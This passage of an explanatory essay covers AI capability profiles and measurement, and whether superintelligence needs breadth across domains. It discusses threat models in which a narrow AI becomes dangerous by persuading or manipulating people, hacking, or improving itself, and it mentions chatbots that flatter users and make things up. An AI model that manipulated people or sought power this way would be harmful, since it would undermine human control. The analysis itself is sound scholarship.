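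Burnell and colleagues agree that a list of human abilities may not suit machines. They expect some parts of human cognition to be irrelevant to AI systems, which already have abilities people lack, such as taking in text directly without seeing or hearing it. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They acknowledge that better software around a model then makes it seem more intelligent, and that a test of memory for historical facts becomes a test of web searching if the system can look up the answers.

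### Predicting success from what a task demands

In 2025, Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues introduced ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), which starts from the tasks instead of the test-takers. They wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands, including scales for logical reasoning, attention, knowledge of the natural sciences, and how unusual the question is. Each level has a written description, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for the hardest questions. A language model used these descriptions to rate about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks.

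A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Its profile consists of 18 abilities, one per scale, in the same units as the questions' demands. A model with an ability of 4 in reasoning and 2 in chemistry will probably fail a question that demands level 3 in both, and the profile shows that chemistry is the likely reason.

The ratings also show what a benchmark actually tests. Zhou and colleagues found that a set of civil-service exam questions intended to measure logical reasoning also required a good deal of specialist knowledge and metacognition. A low score could therefore come from a lack of knowledge as easily as from poor reasoning.

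The researchers trained a separate statistical predictor for each language model, using each question's 18 demand levels and whether the model had answered it correctly. For models such as GPT-4o, the predictions were right about 88 per cent of the time. They were more accurate than predictions based on the text of the questions without the scales, especially on unfamiliar tasks. An accuracy of 88 per cent is less impressive for a model that answers 80 per cent of the questions correctly, because always predicting success would be right 80 per cent of the time. The advantage on unfamiliar tasks is better evidence that the scales capture something real.

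Zhou and colleagues criticise factor analysis because its factors depend on which systems are in the sample. Adding fifty small models, or removing everything released before 2025, can change how many factors there are and what each one means. A question rated level 3 for reasoning on ADeLe keeps that rating when a new model appears, so results from different years remain comparable.

The drawback of this stability is that people chose the 18 scales and wrote the levels. With factor analysis, researchers can at least see from the data when two supposed abilities always rise and fall together. A question may also be hard for a language model for reasons that no human description mentions, such as the way the model's input splits words into pieces. Researchers can detect such cases because the predictors will do badly on those questions.

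### Four axes for people and machines

In September 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab extended Epoch's one-dimensional index to several dimensions and included groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the AI models.

A single scale can't represent a person who beats a model on one test and loses to it on another. Three volunteers answered essentially every question correctly on VPCT, a set of simple visual physics puzzles that many models have found hard. On GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test, people with or studying for doctorates in other subjects scored 22 per cent, slightly below chance, while the best model in the data scored 94.6 per cent. If the same person beat a model on VPCT and lost to it on GPQA Diamond, Epoch's formula would require the person's capability number to be both higher and lower than the model's. Any other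 curve that rises with capability would lead to the same contradiction.

The Lab's model gives each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark four positive weights, *a*₁ to *a*₄:

expected score = *c* + (1 − *c*) × σ(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *a*₃θ₃ + *a*₄θ₄ − *d*)

Here *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch's index, and *c* is the score from guessing, such as 25 per cent on a four-option test. The Lab named each axis by looking at which benchmarks depended most purely on it.

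| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
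| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests | Below people, but on data from old models |

The last row is mostly an artefact, because nobody had run the purest benchmarks of that axis on models released after mid-2024. The Lab also interprets the second row cautiously, because its tests reward recall across a whole field more than the ability to do research.

On a standard measure of how well a model predicts scores it wasn't fitted to, the four-axis version beat the one-axis version by about 1,000 points (standard error 33). Most of that gain came from the extra axes, since the four-axis version without the Lab's additional assumptions was only about 107 points worse than the final one. This is strong evidence that a single number is inadequate for a table containing both people and machines, but it doesn't contradict the finding that one number works fairly well for machines alone.

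The profile is much less reliable. Only 6 per cent of the possible scores exist, about six for each test-taker, and many different sets of axes fit them equally well. To get a stable answer, the Lab assumed that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and it favoured results that placed each new model in a family above its predecessor. Without these assumptions, repeated runs split between two sets of axes. Runs also split when the Lab used only three axes.

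Even in the final version, the placement of the human groups varied between runs. Six of the ten runs put the best models above average adults on fluid intelligence, and four put them below. The Lab's main forecast has AI reaching the level of domain experts on that axis by spring 2027, but its table contains no expert scores on any of the three puzzle tests that define the axis. The experts' lead over generalists on this axis comes largely from assuming that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. A chemist may know far more chemistry than an engineer without being any better at coloured-grid puzzles, so testing a few dozen experts on the puzzles would improve the forecast more than refining the statistics.

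The Lab's formula adds the four abilities together, so a strong one can offset a weak one. The Lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the fitting procedure did not converge. A mixed version converged only under heavy constraints and predicted worse. These results slightly favour the additive formula as a description of benchmark scores, though the data may be too sparse to fit the more demanding one.

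### Choosing the domains and comparing the profiles

Publishing a profile avoids choosing weights, but someone still has to choose the domains. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed and hearing but leave out movement. Burnell and colleagues treat speed separately and list attention and social cognition as their own domains. Both lists have ten entries, but a model could score evenly across one and unevenly across the other.

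How finely the domains are divided matters as much. Hendrycks and colleagues count memory storage and memory retrieval separately, but earlier versions of CHC theory treated them as one ability. If we merge them and give GPT-5 the average of its two memory scores, its arithmetic mean rises from 57 to 61, and its geometric mean rises from zero to 54 because no domain is now at zero. Fourati applied a weighted geometric mean to the component skills within reasoning, and GPT-5's score there fell from 70 per cent to 19 because one of the skills is at zero. A geometric mean taken only across domains still lets strengths offset weaknesses within each domain.

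No practical list of domains is detailed enough to catch every weakness. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) studies how unevenly models generate ideas across scientific topics, and a single score for science would hide those differences. But a longer profile is also more likely to show false differences. If two identical models take tests in ten domains, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of showing a significant difference by luck, the chance of at least one false difference is 40 per cent. With a hundred domains, it is over 99 per cent.

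When each of two systems is ahead in some domains, their profiles alone are not enough to choose between them. Fourati's second example uses the scores of four models on 17 benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro leads overall under every rule he considers for combining the scores, with a coherence score of 67 per cent. The order of the next two depends on the rule. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58 to 57) but a lower geometric mean (40 to 42). Most of the reversal comes from one test of understanding computer screens, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 per cent and Sonnet 36.2.

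That test matters a great deal to a company that wants software to operate its booking system, but not to one that wants help with mathematics. Each company can set a minimum for every ability the job requires, reject any model that falls short, and compare the rest on cost or on the ability that matters most. It will still need to try the remaining models on its own work. Burnell and colleagues recommend such trials before any deployment, because researchers do not yet know how much a weakness in one ability affects performance in a real job.

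## Whether superintelligence requires breadth across domains

Definitions of superintelligence usually allow few weaknesses or none. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

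I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, but his argument for an intelligence explosion relies only on its ability to design machines. A machine that was better than every engineer at this could start the explosion even if it were bad at other activities, such as writing poetry.

### Four definitions

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made "superintelligence" the usual term. He defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" allows exceptions, so a superintelligence need not match or exceed humans in every domain. Someone must also decide which domains are "of interest".

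AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky included breadth in his definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization here means steering events towards outcomes the system prefers, and he measured it by how rare such outcomes are. If only one in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the one the system achieves, it has exerted log₂ 1,024, or 10, bits of optimization. "Efficient" means that the resources used also count, and "cross-domain" means that the system can optimize in many kinds of situation.

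In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky explained that he wanted a definition that didn't depend on humans. He wrote that giving machines an IQ test would be like the Wright brothers judging their aeroplane by a "Fly-Q" test standardized on pigeons. He also wanted to give credit for creative shortcuts, such as winning a real-life chess game by lifting the opponent's queen off the board, which a chess engine wouldn't find because it searches only legal moves.

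Yudkowsky had proposed dividing optimization by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky then wrote, that this made little sense and that one should instead describe how output on each task varies with each input. Another commenter compared a supercomputer that thinks like a third-grader with a phone that thinks like a second-grader using a thousandth of the resources. Most people would still call the supercomputer more intelligent. Yudkowsky conceded that the division was crude and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which some pairs of minds can't be ranked.

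In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) uses a wider term, "hyperintelligence", which covers both superintelligence and savant systems that are far better than people at some things but have serious deficits in others. Her examples of savant systems are today's chatbots, which can write ten pages in seconds but also make up facts, tell users what they want to hear and sometimes behave erratically. She therefore concludes that hyperintelligence already exists.

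Schneider distinguishes these chatbots from chess programs, which work in a single domain. Chilson and Schwitzgebel summarize her idea more loosely, mentioning only a mixture of abilities with some below the human standard and at least one above it. Taken literally, their summary might cover a chess engine, though they too have broader systems in mind.

Schneider rejects the view, held by many writers, that AI will become humanlike before it becomes superintelligent, because no designer would reduce a system's superhuman abilities just to make it match a person. A savant system could become superintelligent by losing its weaknesses, without ever having a humanlike range of abilities.

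Three imaginary systems show how far these definitions differ: a chess engine, a system that is superhuman only at persuasion, and one that is superhuman only at AI research.

| Definition | Chess engine | Persuader | AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | No | No | No |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | No | No | No |
| Yudkowsky's cross-domain optimization | Hardly any | Some, through the people it persuades | Possibly a lot, through the systems it builds |
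| Schneider's savant system | No | Yes, if it can handle many topics | Yes, if it can handle many topics |

Someone who says that superintelligence requires breadth may mean any of three things:

- Breadth is part of the meaning of the word.
- A system needs breadth to be very powerful or dangerous.
- A system needs breadth to be very good at even one hard thing.

### Breadth as a matter of meaning

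Good and Bostrom both define "superintelligence" to include breadth across domains. This fits ordinary usage, since hardly anyone would call Deep Blue, which only played chess, superintelligent. But a system too narrow to meet the definition could still be dangerous.

It is less clear how much breadth superintelligence requires. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, sets the bar for artificial general intelligence at the point where nobody can find a way in which AI is less capable than people. It also acknowledges that adult humans are not smarter than chimpanzees in every way. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee remembered the positions of briefly flashed numerals better than university students did, although people who practised the task later did about as well. If being more intelligent required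 being better at everything, one memory task could therefore be enough to deny that humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees.

Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to greatly outperform people in "virtually all domains of interest", so a machine could qualify even if people kept some strengths, provided those were few or outside the domains of interest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some strengths for as long as brains and computers work differently, so they think hyperintelligence is much more likely than a machine that beats people at nearly everything. They would rather stop ranking AI as narrow, general or superintelligent.

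### The objection that there is no single scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly goes further in his 2017 blog post *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. If it had only one, he argues, we could rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus, a cat and a blue whale, and he knows of no evidence for such a ranking. A post in The New Atlantis agrees, adding that dogs read human faces and voices in ways chimpanzees can't, while crows are better with tools. It acknowledges that human abilities correlate but argues that this doesn't help to rank a dog against a crow.

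In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that Bostrom relies on treating intelligence as a single quantity when he argues that machines would pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence. Bostrom expresses the growth rate of intelligence as the effort put into improving a system divided by how hard the system is to improve. Once the system improves itself, that effort grows with its intelligence.

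Suppose, for example, that the growth rate equals the square of intelligence, *I*, which starts at 1:

d*I*/d*t* = *I*², so *I* = 1 / (1 − *t*)

Intelligence then becomes infinite at *t* = 1. But another scale, *J* = 1 − 1/*I*, ranks all systems in the same order, and *J* = *t*.

| Time (*t*) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence as *I* | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Intelligence as *J* | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

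The same growth is explosive on the first scale and linear on the second. Davis is right that we can't infer speed from such equations until someone justifies the units.

*Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that Bostrom offered his equations only as illustrations and wrote that one could use a profile with many dimensions instead. Bostrom also wrote that even if we knew a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do.

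MIRI prefers the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument. If people can build systems that program better than people do, those systems can build even better programmers. If programming ability also correlates with other reasoning abilities, those should improve too. This argument doesn't require an overall scale of intelligence, but it assumes that the correlation holds for systems that improve themselves, which the benchmark studies can't yet show.

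Stating the forecast in terms of achievements also helps. Switching between the two scales in the table doesn't change the date on which a machine first programs better than every human, or the date on which it first does better science than every human. Someone who predicts a sudden rise can therefore predict a short gap between those dates without claiming that intelligence doubled or trebled in between.

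### What dominance can answer

A machine that beat people in every dimension of intelligence would be smarter than people, even without a single scale that combined those dimensions. Such dominance is enough to refute the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, illustrates this with baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit. Every professional centre fielder is far better than the post's author at all of these, so each is plainly the better player, even though nobody has to combine the skills into one number.

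A reader of the post objected that we know what skills baseball requires but not what skills make up intelligence. This matters because the more skills intelligence includes, the harder dominance is to achieve. The baseball example shows that superhuman intelligence is a coherent idea, but it doesn't show whether anyone could build it.

"On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines" (2017), a parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, applies the objection to size. It argues that no machine can be larger than a human because largeness has no single measure. According to the parody, a machine might exceed people in height, volume or weight, people vary in all three, and any future machine will surely be larger on some measures and smaller on others. AGI Friday quotes the argument approvingly as an answer to objections like Kelly's.

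The parody shows that "no machine can exceed us" does not follow from "there are many measures". A container ship is taller, heavier and bulkier than any person, so it is larger by any measure. A ten-metre flagpole that weighs 50 kilograms is far taller than a person but lighter than most adults, so whether it is "larger" depends on the measure. Current AI systems are more like the flagpole, since they are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and the parody does not show that they will become more like the ship.

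In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares concede that intelligence isn't a simple scalar and that progress may run into bottlenecks. But animal intelligence isn't a scalar either, and there is still a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees. They argue that a similar gap could open between machines and people.

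This reply relies on humans being far ahead of chimpanzees in the abilities that decide which species controls the other's future. It doesn't require dominance, since chimpanzees may keep an advantage in a few tasks. The comparison shows that a large difference in power doesn't require a single scale, but not that an equally large difference above us is possible. Part of the human advantage comes from knowledge that millions of people have accumulated and written down, so the gap between one untaught person and one chimpanzee is much smaller than the gap between the species.

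Kelly also argues that engineers can't optimize everything at once, and that a mind built to do everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. This argument is harder to answer by appealing to dominance. He may well be right when machines are compared with other machines. But a general machine that scores 60 in every domain would lose to specialists that score 100 in theirs and still dominate a person who scores 40 in every domain. The trade-offs would rule out superintelligence only if they kept the general machine below human level in some important domain, even with far more computing power than a brain has.

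Kelly also points out that machines as a group outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. Software may differ because programs are easier to combine than physical machines are; a language model can call a chess engine, for example.

### Whether danger requires breadth

Superhuman ability in one domain needn't bring any power. A chess engine, for example, can't prevent someone from unplugging it. A superhuman persuader is harder to dismiss as powerless, because it could get people to supply the abilities it lacks, such as programming, accountancy and law.

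*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post from 2014, uses a small model to examine such lopsided systems. It scores social, spatial and scientific intelligence from 0 to 100 and multiplies the three scores to get a system's power. It assumes that these three systems would take equal effort to build.

| System | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
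| Weak at science | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Lopsided | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

Multiplying the scores penalises imbalance, and a score of 0 in any column would leave a system with no power. The lopsided system still scores highest. The post concludes that the most dangerous AI might have a bare minimum of general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one domain.

The model shows that this is possible, but its numbers are invented. The ranking also depends on where zero falls on each scale. Subtracting 4 points from every score would change the products to 216, 256 and 96, and put the lopsided system last. Multiplying scores makes sense only on ratio scales, and no one has such a scale for social intelligence.

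The post also considers combining specialists. If the system (100, 5, 5) combined perfectly with one that scored (5, 100, 5), they would score (100, 100, 5), a power of 50,000. If they worked together badly, they might achieve only (21, 21, 5), or 2,205, which is less than the first system had alone. The danger a group of narrow systems could pose therefore depends heavily on how well they pass work to one another.

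Readers of the post disagreed about how much a narrow system could do. One argued that a narrow system has only one approach, which has to work, while a general system can search through many. Another answered that a narrow tool becomes a lopsided intelligence as soon as a person uses it, because the person provides the general part. The persuader would also rely on people for general ability, but it would still need some idea of whom to persuade and whether their work was any good. Its helpers would work at human speed and might change their minds.

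Weaknesses could also defeat a system that tried something very ambitious. A commenter on AGI Friday expects future systems to avoid tasks they do badly, just as people turn on the light before entering a dark room. But anyone attempting something that ambitious will run into tasks they can't avoid. The commenter concludes that catastrophe from AI is still possible but would look stranger than most people imagine.

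An AI may need some breadth to be dangerous, but that breadth need not extend to virtually all domains. MIRI lists the abilities that interest Bostrom for this purpose: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom expects a self-improving AI to prefer electrical engineering to impressionist painting. Davis doubts that even these abilities would bring power in proportion to intelligence. He points out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared without any comparable gain in power. An elephant, for example, has a far larger brain than a mouse but doesn't rule over mice.

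GPT-6 Astra provides some evidence from a real system. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI designated it the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. Under the April 2025 version of that framework, one way to reach that level was to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Yet in OpenAI's own results, Astra scored below rival models on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in more than a hundred subjects.

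This counts against the idea that the most dangerous model must be ahead in every domain. But it doesn't show that a truly narrow system, such as a chess engine, could be as dangerous. Trailing other very capable models on that exam doesn't make Astra ignorant, and its general skills in reading, planning and programming probably help it attack computers. The designation is also the company's own judgement.

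### Whether depth requires breadth

Chess and go programs show that a system can be superhuman in one domain without being competent in another. Both games have fixed rules, and a program can check within seconds whether it has won. The harder problems that people hope a superintelligence would solve, such as curing a disease or running an economy, have neither fixed rules nor a quick test of success.

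Persuasion draws on other domains. Davis argues that a machine would be at a very great disadvantage in manipulating people if it didn't understand what they consider moral. To talk a bank manager into an unusual loan, it would also have to know something about lending and what the manager fears. So a system would need at least ordinary competence in many subjects to be superhuman at persuasion.

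An AI specialized in AI research might gain breadth later. If it couldn't interpret pictures, it could design and train a system that could. MIRI suggests that people could leave computer vision to a blind but otherwise capable AI. On this view, great depth in one special domain leads to breadth and doesn't require it first.

To fill a gap in its abilities by building a new system, an AI researcher must be able to tell whether that system is improving. It can test a vision system against photographs that people have already labelled. MIRI notes that progress on ethical questions is much harder to observe because people disagree about the answers. The AI researcher might therefore fill some gaps quickly and leave others open for a long time. MIRI leaves open whether other abilities would keep up with programming or lag far behind.

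AI research may also need more than engineering skill. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both case studies. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

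These findings only partly support the claim that depth requires breadth. They suggest that research takes some ability beyond engineering, but that ability could be another skill within AI research, such as judging which experiment would answer a question. A specialist might learn it without becoming good at anything else. There are also only two case studies, and both used models older than Astra.

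Even if engineering were the only thing a system did well, it would speed up research to some extent. If a share *p* of a project's time goes on work that a machine does *s* times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one stage of a process has a limited effect because the other stages still take as long as before. Suppose a project takes ten months, six of them on programming and four on choosing what to test and judging the results. A machine that programs 100 times as fast cuts the project to just over four months, a speedup of about 2.5 times. A machine that programs a million times as fast would do hardly any better. Once one stage is almost instant, only improvement in the other stages can make much difference. This is the best reason to think that depth on hard problems eventually requires breadth.

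### Whether thinking can replace experiment

Some of those other stages involve waiting for physical processes. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that no intelligence could work out how cells age just by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it. Someone has to run many experiments, and living things take time to respond.

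Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message" (2008) suggests that people badly underestimate how much can be inferred from a little data. In it, a world of very intelligent people receives a slow series of images from outside their universe. They spend years thinking about each image, and from a small number they work out a great deal about the physics of the senders' world. Yudkowsky claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would consider general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame.

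Probability theory shows where the two sides disagree. When new data arrive, the odds between two hypotheses change as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(data | first hypothesis) / P(data | second hypothesis)

If two hypotheses predict the data equally well, the data don't change the odds between them, however intelligent the reasoner is. The predictions of Newton's theory and general relativity for an apple's fall differ by less than one part in a billion, which no webcam can detect. Yudkowsky allows for this by saying that relativity might not be the reasoner's favourite hypothesis. An intelligent reasoner can think of relativity early, but needs better measurements to choose it over Newton's theory.

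Intelligence can also reduce the number of experiments. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds makes mice live longer and that the compounds don't interfere with one another. Testing each compound on a separate group of mice takes 1,000 groups. A cleverer researcher numbers the compounds from 1 to 1,000 in ten-digit binary and uses one group per digit. The first group gets every compound whose first digit is 1, the second gets every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The right compound's number has a 1 for each group that lives longer and a 0 for each group that doesn't. This method needs only ten groups, but it takes just as long because the researcher still has to wait for the mice to grow old.

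Davis observes that a faster machine only saves time, because a slower one could do the same work eventually. MIRI answers that saving time is what makes a machine powerful. At a million times human speed, a community of artificial scientists could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. That could transform mathematics, where most of the work is thinking. But if a new drug takes one year of thought and nine years of trials, the same speed-up reduces ten years to nine years and about 32 seconds. MIRI accepts that a discovery might depend on something slow, such as building a particle accelerator, but advises against relying on such delays for safety.

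David Silver and Richard Sutton, who study how machines learn by trial and error, defend experience for a different reason in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025). They argue that systems trained mainly on human writing can't go far beyond what people already know, and that future systems will learn mostly from the results of their own actions. For example, Google DeepMind's mathematical system AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more, with software checking each step.

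Silver and Sutton agree with Kelly that experience is necessary, but they expect machines to gather it themselves and eventually surpass people by doing so. They add that acting in the physical world takes time, and that this may slow self-improvement. A new drug, for example, will still need trials even if an AI designed it.

Machines may become superhuman first in domains where each attempt takes few resources and its result is quick to check. A proof checker can check a proof in seconds, whereas a doctor may have to wait ten years to learn whether a treatment prevented heart attacks. An AI system working in a thousand hospitals could follow far more patients than any doctor, and good simulations might replace some clinical trials, but the system would still have to wait ten years to observe a treatment's ten-year effects.
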